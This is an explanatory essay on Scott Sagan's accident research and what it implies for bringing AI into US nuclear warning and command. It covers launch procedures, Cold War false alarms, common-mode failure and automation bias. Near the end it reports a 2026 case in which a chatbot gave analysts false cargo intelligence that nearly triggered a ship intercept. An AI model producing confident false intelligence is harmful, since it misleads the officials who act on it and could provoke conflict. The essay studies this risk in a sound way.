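# Scott Sagan on artificial intelligence in nuclear command and decision-making

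## What Sagan has said about AI, and how nuclear command works

Scott D. Sagan (born 1955) is an American political scientist at Stanford University who studies how states and their armed forces handle nuclear weapons. His best-known book, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), uses the history of American nuclear accidents and false warnings to argue that good safeguards do not rule out serious failures. That argument matters again because the nuclear powers are bringing artificial intelligence into the systems that warn of an attack and inform a leader's response. Sagan has said very little in public about AI himself. Most of what his work can contribute must be inferred from research that predates the current technology, so it helps to distinguish those inferences from his own statements.

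Sagan took a doctorate at Harvard in 1983 with a thesis on deterrence theory. In 1984–85 he worked at the Pentagon for the Organization of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which serves the country's most senior military officers, as special assistant to its director and as a staff officer in its nuclear and chemical division. He then spent a year as a consultant to its strategic nuclear policy branch. He has taught at Stanford since 1987, and from 1998 to 2011 he was co-director of its Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). His *Curriculum Vitae* (Sagan, 2026), dated January, lists the co-directorship as current. CISAC's *Scott Sagan named Inaugural Harry Frank Guggenheim Fellow*, from September 2026, describes him as a professor of political science and senior fellow, and a later CISAC biography puts the co-directorship in the past; these later pages are more reliable. He also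 holds a fellowship in nuclear ethics at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs for 2026–2027.

### How a US launch decision runs

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, sensors, computers, procedures and links that leaders use to learn of an attack, decide what to do, and send orders to nuclear forces. Every nuclear-armed state has some version of it. In a long-range missile attack on the United States, the American version would work roughly like this.

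Early warning means detecting a missile attack and assessing what has been detected. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within about a minute of launch. Some minutes later, when the missiles have climbed above the horizon, ground radars detect them too. Under a US rule called dual phenomenology, both kinds of sensor must confirm a warning of attack. Heat and radar echoes are different physical phenomena, so whatever causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor should not cause one in the other. For example, sunlight reflecting off high clouds may look like a rocket plume to a satellite, but it does not produce a radar echo.

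Officers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, then judge whether the data show a real attack. They check that the sensors are working, look at where the missiles came from and where they are heading, and report how confident they are. Most alerts go no further, because countries often launch rockets for tests and to put satellites into orbit.

If the assessment points to an attack, the Pentagon's National Military Command Center connects the president with senior advisers on a secure call, normally including the secretary of defense and the head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces. The president hears what the sensors show, how sure the assessors are, how long remains before impact, and which responses the military has prepared. A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and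 one from a submarine off the coast may take less than half that. Detection and assessment use some of that time, and sending the order to the crews takes more, so the president may have a few minutes to decide.

The time pressure comes from the option to launch under attack, which means launching one's own missiles after warning of an attack and before the attacking warheads destroy them. American land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions an enemy knows, so a president who waits for the first explosions could lose many of them. Missile submarines at sea are much harder to find and would still be able to retaliate. US plans allow the president to launch under attack but don't require it. A president who does so acts on sensor data alone, before any warhead has landed to confirm the warning.

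Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. A military aide carries a briefcase with the means to communicate and the list of prepared options. The president carries a card of codes, and reading out the right one proves the president's identity to the command center, but not that the decision is wise.

Staff then turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short coded order in a fixed format, and send it to the forces over several channels. Launch crews compare its codes with codes they keep under lock. In a missile launch center, two people must act together to fire. The crews can check that the order is authentic, but not whether the warning behind it was true. Missiles in silos can launch within minutes of the order arriving, submarines take somewhat longer, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

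### Where AI could enter

Software could come into this sequence at four points without anyone giving a machine authority to launch.

At the sensors, a trained model could distinguish rocket plumes from fires, reflections and other sources of heat. A mistake here is either a false alarm or a missed attack. During assessment, software could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single picture with a confidence score, and officers might then see the picture before the data. In the conference, AI could support the decision by summarising the situation, predicting how an adversary will react, or ranking the options. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns of commanders receiving menus of responses generated by an algorithm. In transmission, AI could route messages around damaged links or spot an intruder in the network. Errors there could delay or corrupt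 the president's order, but would not alter the judgement behind it.

Outsiders can't easily establish how much of this has already happened, because the systems are secret. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI tools into both nuclear command and conventional forces. The association's article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* is more cautious about timing, and treats the entry of AI into NC3 systems as likely over the next decade, along with a larger role in supporting decisions. In Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, the journalist Matthew Gault reports that about a dozen nuclear specialists he questioned in July 2025 thought combining AI with nuclear command was inevitable and probably under way. He adds that General Anthony Cotton,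 then in charge of US nuclear forces, had said publicly that those forces need AI.

Few of these writers want AI kept out altogether. Mallory Stewart, a former assistant secretary of state for arms control, told Gault that cutting it off entirely would also be a problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises an expert roundtable held that February, covers both the dangers of AI in NC3 and uses of AI that might lower nuclear risk. An error would be much more serious at some of the four points of entry than at others, and a general verdict on "AI in nuclear command" tends to hide that difference.

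### Sagan's own words

Sagan made his most direct public remark on the subject on 16 July 2025, at the closing press conference of the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War at the University of Chicago. Laureates and nuclear specialists had met there for three days to draft advice to governments. Gault, who covered the assembly for WIRED, quoted one sentence from Sagan, who said that AI and other emerging technologies were influencing the nuclear world as well as daily life.

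In the published report, Sagan's remark is a general one about the times, and he does not identify a part of the command system, estimate the danger or recommend anything. Other coverage of the afternoon suggests that he was mostly concerned with the spread of nuclear weapons. According to CBS News' *Nobel Laureates, experts gather at University of Chicago* (2025), he argued that if Ukraine lost its sovereignty to a Russia that made nuclear threats, other countries would want to follow Russia's example and acquire nuclear weapons. He also said that if Iran got the bomb, Saudi Arabia would probably follow and Turkey would take an interest. The University of Chicago Magazine's account of the same panel, *Life itself*, does not mention Sagan.

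The assembly discussed AI at length in closed sessions. CBS News lists among their subjects how AI could reduce or worsen nuclear risks, and the history and future of nuclear close calls, which is Sagan's own field. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) notes that those panels were off the record, so anything Sagan contributed there is not public. In its declaration, the assembly asks nuclear states to keep human control over nuclear command, but the declaration is a collective text and poor evidence of what any one participant thinks.

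Nine years earlier, Sagan had written about a related subject, autonomous weapons. He led an American Academy of Arts and Sciences project on ethics, technology and war, and edited two issues of the academy's journal *Daedalus* that came out of it. In his introduction to the first, *Ethics, Technology & War*, Sagan (2016) listed autonomous robots, drones, precision-guided weapons and cyber weapons among the technologies changing warfare. He saw grounds for optimism, because such weapons might spare civilians, and for concern, because they might make force too easy to use. He also introduced an essay by the political scientist Michael Horowitz on autonomous weapons and robots that can replace human decision-making in combat. Horowitz asks whether anyone can be held accountable for what these machines do.

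None of this concerned nuclear command. The two nuclear essays in the issue dealt with targeting, deterrence and the laws of war, and Sagan introduced them separately, as essays about "an older military technology". The introduction uses "early warning" to mean warning of civil wars and mass atrocities, where better data analysis might help peacekeepers and doctors. A reader who searches Sagan's writing for "early warning" and "technology" could easily mistake this passage for a comment on missile warning.

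One line in that essay is relevant here. Sagan listed overconfidence, complacency, and a failure to see that new technologies create new dilemmas among the dangers that come with success. He was referring to the wide acceptance of just war theory, the body of thought about when and how war can be moral, but he expresses the same worry about institutions that trust their own record throughout his work on accidents. The companion introduction, Sagan (2017), in *The Changing Rules of War*, is less relevant. Its closing personal observations concern the laws of war and the risks that soldiers and societies should accept to protect civilians. Sagan also wrote there that the project's members had not sought a consensus on specific military technologies.

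Sagan's list of publications goes back to 1976 and, as of January 2026, contains no title on AI in nuclear command. The nearest entries are about the setting in which AI would operate: a 2004 article on why adding more nuclear security forces may produce less security, another from the same year on learning from accidents, and a 2021 newspaper piece with the lawyer Allen Weiner arguing against answering cyberattacks with nuclear weapons. In December 2025 Sagan and Shreya Lad published a critique of *A House of Dynamite*, Kathryn Bigelow's film about American officials who have minutes to respond to a single incoming missile. One of the courses on the list is called "Managing Hazardous Technologies", but none of the courses or his current research projects has AI in its title. The list gives only selected opinion pieces and leaves out interviews, so a passing comment on AI could be missing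 from it, though a sustained argument is less likely to be.

*The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), which Sagan edited with the political scientist Vipin Narang, comes closer in theme. In their summary, Narang and Sagan blame the growing fragility of deterrence partly on technologies that leave arsenals vulnerable and partly on an information environment that spreads falsehoods quickly. AI could make both problems worse, but that is an extension of the book's theme, not Sagan's stated view.

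The most likely reason for Sagan's silence on AI is that he was mostly writing about other subjects in the decade when it became a practical matter for military planners. CISAC says his research has shifted over the past decade towards ethics, including public attitudes to the use of nuclear weapons. His next book, for Cambridge University Press, is about ethics and nuclear weapons. Announcing the fellowship, Sagan said its questions included whether an attack on a would-be proliferator's nuclear program is ever justified, and how the laws of armed conflict apply to nuclear targeting.

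*AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates met again in Rome in July 2026 and that more than a dozen of them signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. Speakers from OpenAI, the Carnegie Endowment and the Arms Control Association took part in a session there on AI in nuclear weapon systems, but Sagan was not on the panel.

Some of the best-known work on AI and nuclear weapons comes from Sagan's Stanford colleagues and is easily credited to him by mistake, but he did not co-author any of the work described here. Herbert Lin, who is also at CISAC, set out the drawbacks and benefits of AI in nuclear weapons systems in a 2025 article and discussed them on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2025). Slovic and Lin (2026) argued in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI could contribute to a nuclear war by speeding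 up escalation and flooding leaders with information. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution has studied how language models behave in simulated crises.

### The Doomsday Clock

Sagan shares responsibility for one series of public statements that addresses AI and nuclear weapons together, the annual Doomsday Clock statements. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945, sets the clock each January to show how close its experts think humanity is to destroying itself. Its Science and Security Board decides the time and explains its decision in a statement. Sagan joined the board in February 2020, just after that year's announcement, so the first setting he could have influenced was that of 2021.

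AI has become more prominent in the board's reasoning since then. In January 2025 the board moved the Clock to 89 seconds to midnight and asked in its statement how far governments would let machines make military decisions, including those about nuclear weapons. In January 2026 it moved the Clock to 85 seconds, the closest to midnight so far. The board also weighs climate change, biological threats and the state of arms control, so AI alone doesn't explain a change in the Clock.

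Sagan's membership on the board is reason to suppose that he finds the statements broadly acceptable, but little else. The board issues its statements collectively, includes specialists in several fields, and does not publish who drafted or objected to a given passage.

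## How safeguards and warning systems produce false alarms

When Sagan wrote *The Limits of Safety*, the United States had kept nuclear weapons for almost half a century without an accidental war or even an accidental nuclear explosion. He wanted to know whether the armed forces had done something clever or had been lucky, so he searched military archives for evidence that would favour one of two competing theories of accidents.

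### Two theories and a hard test

Proponents of high reliability theory studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and concluded that good design and management can make a hazardous technology almost safe. The conditions listed in *High reliability organizations* (2019) include leaders who put safety first, several independent channels for communication and decisions, authority for the people closest to a problem to act quickly, constant training, and learning from accidents and near misses.

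Normal accident theory comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow as they happen. In a tightly coupled system, each step sets off the next so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent. Replacing a careless operator or a bad part therefore will not prevent the next one. A backup may even make things worse, because it adds parts that can interact. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), applies the theory to nuclear alert and launch systems, and finds similar built-in risks in space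 flight, deep-water drilling and chemical plants.

American nuclear forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid mistakes, so they should have been a good case for high reliability theory. If that theory was right, Sagan should have found few close calls, backups that stopped them, and an organisation that learned from each one. If Perrow was right, Sagan should have found many close calls with causes nobody had anticipated, including some caused by the safeguards themselves.

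Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's normal accident theory better than high reliability theory. According to the publisher's summary of *The Limits of Safety*, backups, discipline and trial-and-error learning had not produced a safe arsenal, and a serious accident would happen in the long run without a radical change of posture. That forecast is hard to test because it gives no date. Some safety engineers are dissatisfied with both theories. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the lessons of high reliability research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems, and that engineers should analyse safety across the system as a whole.

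Sagan also gave more weight than Perrow to what people inside an organisation want. Nuclear forces have two conflicting goals. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never be used otherwise. *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014) describes how Pentagon investigators discovered in the 1990s that hackers could take over a radio transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines. The navy changed its procedures so that submarine crews would no longer act immediately on an unexpected launch order. The procedures for land-based missile crews did not change in this way, because in a surprise attack their missiles might be destroyed during the delay.

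Officers also have reason to protect their careers and reputations by blaming an accident on one person or one part, and secrecy makes that explanation hard to challenge. Blair adds that secrecy often kept safety engineers from information they needed to make the weapons less dangerous. Such an organisation will learn poorly from near misses because its reports leave them out. Sagan encountered this problem in the archives. In passages reproduced in Kelly's *Operation Falling Leaves* (2012), Sagan explains that the official reports on a 1962 emergency radar network recorded no serious false warnings, while the log books, unit histories and interviews showed at least three.

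### Moorestown, October 1962

The air force set up that network during the Cuban missile crisis. American warning radars faced north, towards the Soviet Union, and none could detect a missile launched from Cuba. The air force hurriedly turned three other radars south, at Moorestown in New Jersey, Laredo in Texas and Thomasville in Alabama. Their crews expected five minutes' warning at most.

Moorestown began work on 24 October, before the others were ready. Two days later its crew saw a missile on their screens and took a few tense minutes to work out that it was an American Titan II on a test flight from Florida, heading away to the southeast. Nobody had thought to tell the radar crews about test launches. By the next day the air force had arranged advance notice, and American test launches apparently caused no more alarms. Kelly quotes Sagan as acknowledging that this episode supported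 the optimists' view, because a single radar had been enough to recognise a friendly missile and the organisation had learned fast.

The next alarm, shortly before 9 a.m. on 28 October, had a different cause. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, whose list of Cold War mishaps follows Sagan where accounts differ, the Moorestown operators were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. They became confused and telephoned NORAD to say that a missile would hit a point 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. NORAD alerted its whole command. The alarm ended within minutes, after 9:02 passed without an explosion and Moorestown reported what had gone wrong.

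The other radars, which should have contradicted the report, were not operating. The facility that normally told Moorestown about passing satellites had been doing other work because of the crisis. The false missile came from a test, which was itself a safeguard. The alarm ended when no explosion occurred, but that check comes too late for a president who intends to launch under attack.

Laredo came into service later that day and at 5:26 p.m. also produced a false alarm, when its operators mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown, which it trusted more, and Moorestown did not correct the mistake. By the time NORAD's commander heard of the warning, the expected time of impact had passed without a strike.

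### Exercise data at NORAD, November 1979

At 8:50 a.m. on 9 November 1979, officers saw a full-scale Soviet attack on their screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's main and alternate command centers, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The displays showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him.

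NORAD's officers then checked the sensors. Neither the satellites nor the radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles had detected anything. The check took six to eight minutes, depending on the account. NORAD later told Senator Gary Hart that its officers had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start, but another senator, Charles Percy, who was visiting at the time, reportedly described absolute panic.

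NORAD was testing software on its live warning computers when a simulated Soviet attack, designed to look realistic, crossed into the operational display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. But the documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) show that nobody could say how the data had crossed over, and that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. NORAD had seen the danger of testing on live machines and had asked for a separate computer, but the request failed for lack of funds.

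After the false alarm, NORAD received funding for a separate test centre, which it built for $16 million. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, concluded that this kind of false alert should not recur. In March 1980, NORAD's commander assured the head of the air force that strict safeguards would now prevent a repeat.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

The next serious alarm came less than three months later. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The count soon reached 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Within two minutes, SAC had also ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared and then filled again, this time with land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false report, the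 Pentagon's display began to show missiles too. According to an official account published by the National Security Archive, it soon listed 220 intercontinental missiles, all supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater (1980) report in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that every command post decided within minutes that the warning data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, the response continued for a while, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

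This was probably also the night when the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at 3 a.m. and came within a minute of waking President Carter to report 2,200 incoming missiles. The National Security Archive's 2012 account put the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the time of the call much better, because the November alarm began at 8:50.

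The fault was in the equipment that sent NORAD's assessments to the other command posts. To check that the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's officers could not see the errors because they had no display of the outgoing messages.

The separate test centre could not have prevented the fault of 3 June, because test data played no part in it and the centre did not begin work until 29 September. To reproduce the fault, NORAD ran its live system in the same configuration on 6 June. The fault recurred, and bomber crews started their engines for a second time.

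Officials told the press that the chip cost 46 cents. Sagan objected to this sort of explanation because it drew attention to a cheap part and away from a system in which one such part's failure could produce a false report of nuclear attack. The Pentagon also admitted that the messages were badly designed, and NORAD changed them so that line checks no longer looked like attack warnings and officers could see what was being sent. SAC's duty officer would also normally compare NORAD's reports with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. But although NORAD thought faulty computers and communications equipment produced false data two or three times a year, Hart and Goldwater found that nobody had kept records of it before June, which left the organisation unable to learn from those errors.

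Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter that a different, unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert, which is consistent with Perrow's view of accidents. In 1985 the GAO told Congress that the false events had not stopped.

### Does a caught alarm count for or against the system?

The political scientist Bradley Thayer criticised Sagan's reading of this history in a long review essay in the journal *Security Studies* in 1994, and Sagan replied there with an article called "Organized for Accidents". Nobody disputes that people caught every false alarm, and this is the hardest fact for a pessimist to explain.

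Hart and Goldwater made the optimists' case well, arguing that "the total system worked properly" because people had corrected the machines' errors. Their figures support this view. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and similar events, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four cases reached the next level, a threat assessment conference, and none reached the final level, which would have brought in the president. Soviet and Russian systems have also had alarms, including the one that Stanislav Petrov judged false in 1983, and those did not lead to a launch either. GAO was less reassured than the senators, and said in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

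The same close call can show that the safeguards work or that they nearly failed. Sagan calls this "the catch 22 of close calls", as quoted in a Hudson Institute paper. Counting the events doesn't help much. Suppose there have been twenty comparable close calls, each with the same independent chance of ending in war. If that chance were 14 per cent, there would be a 5 per cent probability of surviving all twenty. By the usual statistical standard, twenty close calls with no wars therefore rule out only risks higher than 14 per cent per event.

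People recognized the 1962 alarm as false when the predicted time of impact passed, the 1979 alarm when they checked the sensors, and the 1980 alarm when they checked the sensors and saw that the numbers made no sense. Sagan argued that the later alarms might have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or if relations had been more tense. That is plausible, although the 1962 alarm at Moorestown came during the worst crisis of the Cold War and still did not escalate. The record gives good reason to trust people who have an independent view of the evidence, but much less reason to trust a system in which nobody has one.

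### When backups fail together

Sagan returned to safeguards in 2004, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts had urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan argued that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. He gave three reasons, which apply to many kinds of backups.

Sagan gives three reasons why adding guards can make a system less secure. The first is common-mode failure, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards because they share a cause. Each new guard might also help thieves from the inside, and one such insider may be able to defeat all the others. The second is shirking of responsibility, where people take less care because they believe someone else is also watching. The third is overcompensation, where an organisation that feels safer takes greater risks and uses up the protection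 it has gained. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of a simple security force and added guards to it. The results supported common-mode failure and one of the other two hypotheses. A simulation can show that Sagan's reasoning is coherent, but not how often real guards behave this way.

There had already been a common-mode failure in the warning system. On 24 November 1961 a motor overheated at a relay station in Colorado, and every line between SAC and NORAD went dead, along with SAC's links to the three early warning radars. SAC had several supposedly independent routes, including commercial telephone circuits, but they all ran through that station. Because they had all failed at once, the commander had to consider that the Soviet Union had attacked. Bomber crews started their engines. A B-52 flying near the radar in Greenland then reached it by radio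 and learned that nothing had happened.

A fault shared by two warning channels can cause most of their joint false alarms. To use invented numbers, suppose that each channel gives a false alarm 1 time in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together 1 time in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100). Now add a fault that affects both at once and occurs 1 time in 1,000, or 10 times in 10,000. Joint false alarms rise to about 11 in 10,000, and the shared fault causes ten of those eleven. Even if each channel's own error rate fell to 1 in 1,000, the joint rate would still be about 10 in 10,000.

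This arithmetic applies to AI in early warning, though that is an inference and not something Sagan has written. Dual phenomenology depends on satellites and radars making independent errors. If one AI model interpreted the data from both, the interpretations would not be independent, even though the sensors were. A gap in the model's training data, a bad software update or a tampered input could make it misread both at once, and officers would see two confirmations that came from the same model's error.

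A model's mistakes might also be harder to recognise than those of the failing chip in 1980, which produced different nonsense at each command post. A model that combines all the data into one picture could give every command post the same believable but false account, more like the exercise data of 1979. In that case, checking the sensors directly showed that no attack was under way. Officers would need to keep access to sensor data that does not pass through the model, and have enough practice to read it. Using two models would help less than it seems to if both had learned from the same data.

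The other two mechanisms could also apply to AI. Analysts may check less carefully if they think the model has already checked, and the model's developers may count on the analysts. A government that trusted its improved warning system might feel safe planning to launch sooner.

### AI in the warning system now

Public evidence on how far AI has entered American warning and command systems consists mostly of statements of intent. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Cotton also said that it needed data scientists and spoke of closing a gap on the way to adopting AI in the nuclear systems, which suggests that most of the work still lay ahead. Congress had already stated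 as policy, in the defence act for 2025, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is authentic. Many parts of the command system began as analog equipment and are only now becoming digital, so designers are making decisions about AI while they rebuild much of the surrounding system.

AI could plausibly reduce false alarms. Satellites have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also detect many harmless events, which led to thousands of routine conferences in 1979 and 1980. A model that sorted these detections better would leave officers fewer doubtful cases and more time for each. Software could also quickly check, as officers did on 3 June 1980, whether a reported attack is backed by sensor data and whether its numbers make sense. Hays expects AI to provide faster decision support and a clearer view of the situation, but also lists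 automation risks.

The benefit of an AI model depends on how it is used. If officers use it to find reasons to doubt a warning, it adds a check, and they still have the sensors and their own judgement if it fails. But a model that produces the warning, or the only summary officers see, replaces checks that have worked. Both kinds are hard to test because there has never been a large missile attack on the United States. Developers would have to rely on test launches and simulations, and good performance on simulated attacks is weak evidence that a model would recognise a real one.

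Divided responsibility could also be a problem. In 1980 Hart and Goldwater found that four air force commands shared responsibility for the warning system, and GAO blamed fragmented management for much of the trouble with its computers. Hays reports that Strategic Command now leads the nuclear command enterprise and has a centre for doing so, but that too many responsibilities are still divided among other organisations. A fault shared by satellite and radar analysis would be easy to miss if different organisations were responsible for each.

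## How speed and machine advice affect a leader's judgement

One of the main hopes for AI in nuclear command is that it would give the president more time to decide. Thirty nuclear and AI specialists discussed the idea at a Washington workshop in February 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). Whether AI could do this depends on what takes up the minutes in a decision to launch under attack.

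### Where the minutes go

The US government does not publish a timetable, but a rough estimate is possible. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and satellites take about one minute to detect it. In a televised debate in 2016, Hillary Clinton put the time between a president's order and the launch at about four minutes. The steps in between are harder to estimate. NORAD took six to eight minutes to check its sensors in 1979, but there were no missiles then, so it did not have to wait for radar to detect them. The figures of nine minutes for confirmation and assessment and five for the conference are therefore assumptions, and the time left for the decision depends on them.

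| Step | Minutes | What AI could save |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detection | 1 | Almost nothing |
| Radar confirmation and assessment | 9 | Some of the analysis, but not the wait for radar |
| Conference and briefing | 5 | Time spent preparing the briefing |
| President's decision | 11 | Nothing directly |
| Sending the order and launching | 4 | Very little |

Most of the time AI could save is in assessment. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Software could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with known missile signatures. But it can't make a missile rise above a radar's horizon sooner, or make a frightened person understand a briefing faster. If AI cut assessment to six minutes and the conference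 to three, the president would have 16 minutes instead of 11.

The president would have less time to decide if a submarine launched a missile from close to the coast. With a flight time of 15 minutes, and only four for confirmation and assessment, the president would have about one minute left. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide what to do about a blip on a radar screen.

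Even if AI saves minutes, the president might not get more time to decide. Some workshop participants feared that faster analysis would push leaders to decide faster and so speed up the conflict. Others pointed out that a government can gain decision time in other ways, including by changing its doctrine, and that nobody had compared the risks of those alternatives with the risks of AI.

### If the president can wait

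The most radical way to gain time is to plan not to launch before the warheads land. The president in Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite* does not get that extra time. According to the Washington Examiner's *A House of Dynamite gets a lot wrong. A lot* (2025), an unknown attacker fires one missile from the western Pacific, and officials have less than 20 minutes to respond. The film's writer, Noah Oppenheim, has said that its portrayal is accurate.

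Sagan and Shreya Lad disagree. In their essay "A House of Mistakes", they argue that the film gets so many details wrong that viewers will probably learn counterproductive or even dangerous lessons, though they acknowledge in the subtitle that Bigelow got something "radically right". The summary that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) sent to its readers does not mention AI or how long a real president would have, so it offers little evidence of their views on faster machines. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment was kinder to the film. In *"A House of Dynamite" Shows Why No Leader Should Have a Nuclear Trigger*, Perkovich (2025) called its picture of powerlessness and choice harrowing.

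The film's scenario gives the president little reason to launch quickly. One missile cannot destroy the American silos, which are spread over several states, or the submarines at sea. A president who waited would find out whether and where the warhead exploded, might learn who had fired it, and could still retaliate. In that case, a machine that helped the president launch sooner would be almost useless.

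A large attack on the silos is a harder case, because waiting could mean losing most of the missiles in them. Some strategists think that loss would weaken deterrence enough to justify keeping the option to launch on warning, and AI does not remove that disagreement. Waiting also works only if someone with authority to order retaliation survives. Early warning would still help, because it gives leaders time to leave Washington and bombers time to take off, and a government can reverse both steps.

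The inference is only partly right. A president who can wait has less reason to want machines that speed up a launch, but just as much reason to want ones that find mistakes faster. The inference is also weaker for a country with few weapons or vulnerable ones, which may not be able to ride out an attack.

### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early warning satellites. The computer reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

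Petrov told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had a funny feeling in his gut. The other reasons he gave were that his training had taught him to expect a massive American strike, that nobody would start a war with five missiles, and that the ground radars had not detected anything. In other interviews he added that the satellite system was new and that he did not fully trust it. He was never certain the alarm was false, and later put the odds at about even.

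Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits the outcome to Petrov's character and to instinct more than formal protocol, and says it is uncertain whether an AI system would have reached the same conclusion. Petrov's own stated reasons were more concrete. Software could check two of them, the size of the attack and the lack of radar confirmation. The third is harder to automate because it was a doubt about the system that produced the warning.

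Petrov's case shows that a person can usefully overrule a machine when he has other evidence, some knowledge of the machine's weaknesses, and the nerve to report a doubt. A president with a few minutes and a single summary might have none of these. The case proves less than people often claim, however. Petrov's job was to report what the satellites showed, and other officers and political leaders would still have had to decide on a launch. His rule about five missiles would have failed against a small or accidental attack. He also gave his reasons years later, when he knew he had been right.

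### How advice can mislead the person who decides

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Research discussed at the Federation of American Scientists workshop has found that people often assume a machine's answer is more reliable than a person's, and follow its instructions even when they can see good reasons not to. People who rely on a machine for years may also lose the skill to work without it, and panic when it fails.

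In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American military intelligence report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, a Special Operations Command analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. CNN relied on four unnamed sources, one of whom said that the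 episode "almost started a war".

The error could spread through this chain without anyone handing a decision to a machine, because the familiar format made a guess look like something analysts had checked. Each reader had less reason to doubt it than the one before. Officials caught the error by going back to the evidence, as NORAD's officers did with theirs in 1979. The officials had time to do this, but a president facing incoming missiles might not.

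More information can make matters worse even when it is true. Slovic and Lin describe a hypothetical exercise in which AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official sees this as possible preparation for an attack. The official lacks the context that would make the movement less alarming. AI can also produce such facts faster than anyone can digest them. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch, but that judging whether the launch is a threat takes political and military context that the system may lack.

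Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, is particularly interested in why people don't respond emotionally to accurate numbers, which he and Lin call psychic numbing. They report a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran and a nuclear strike on a city that would end the war sooner and spare American troops. The set-up resembles that of a 2017 study of American attitudes to nuclear weapons by Sagan and the political scientist Benjamin Valentino. Among people told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to the ground war, compared with 27.6 per cent of those told that it would kill 2 million.

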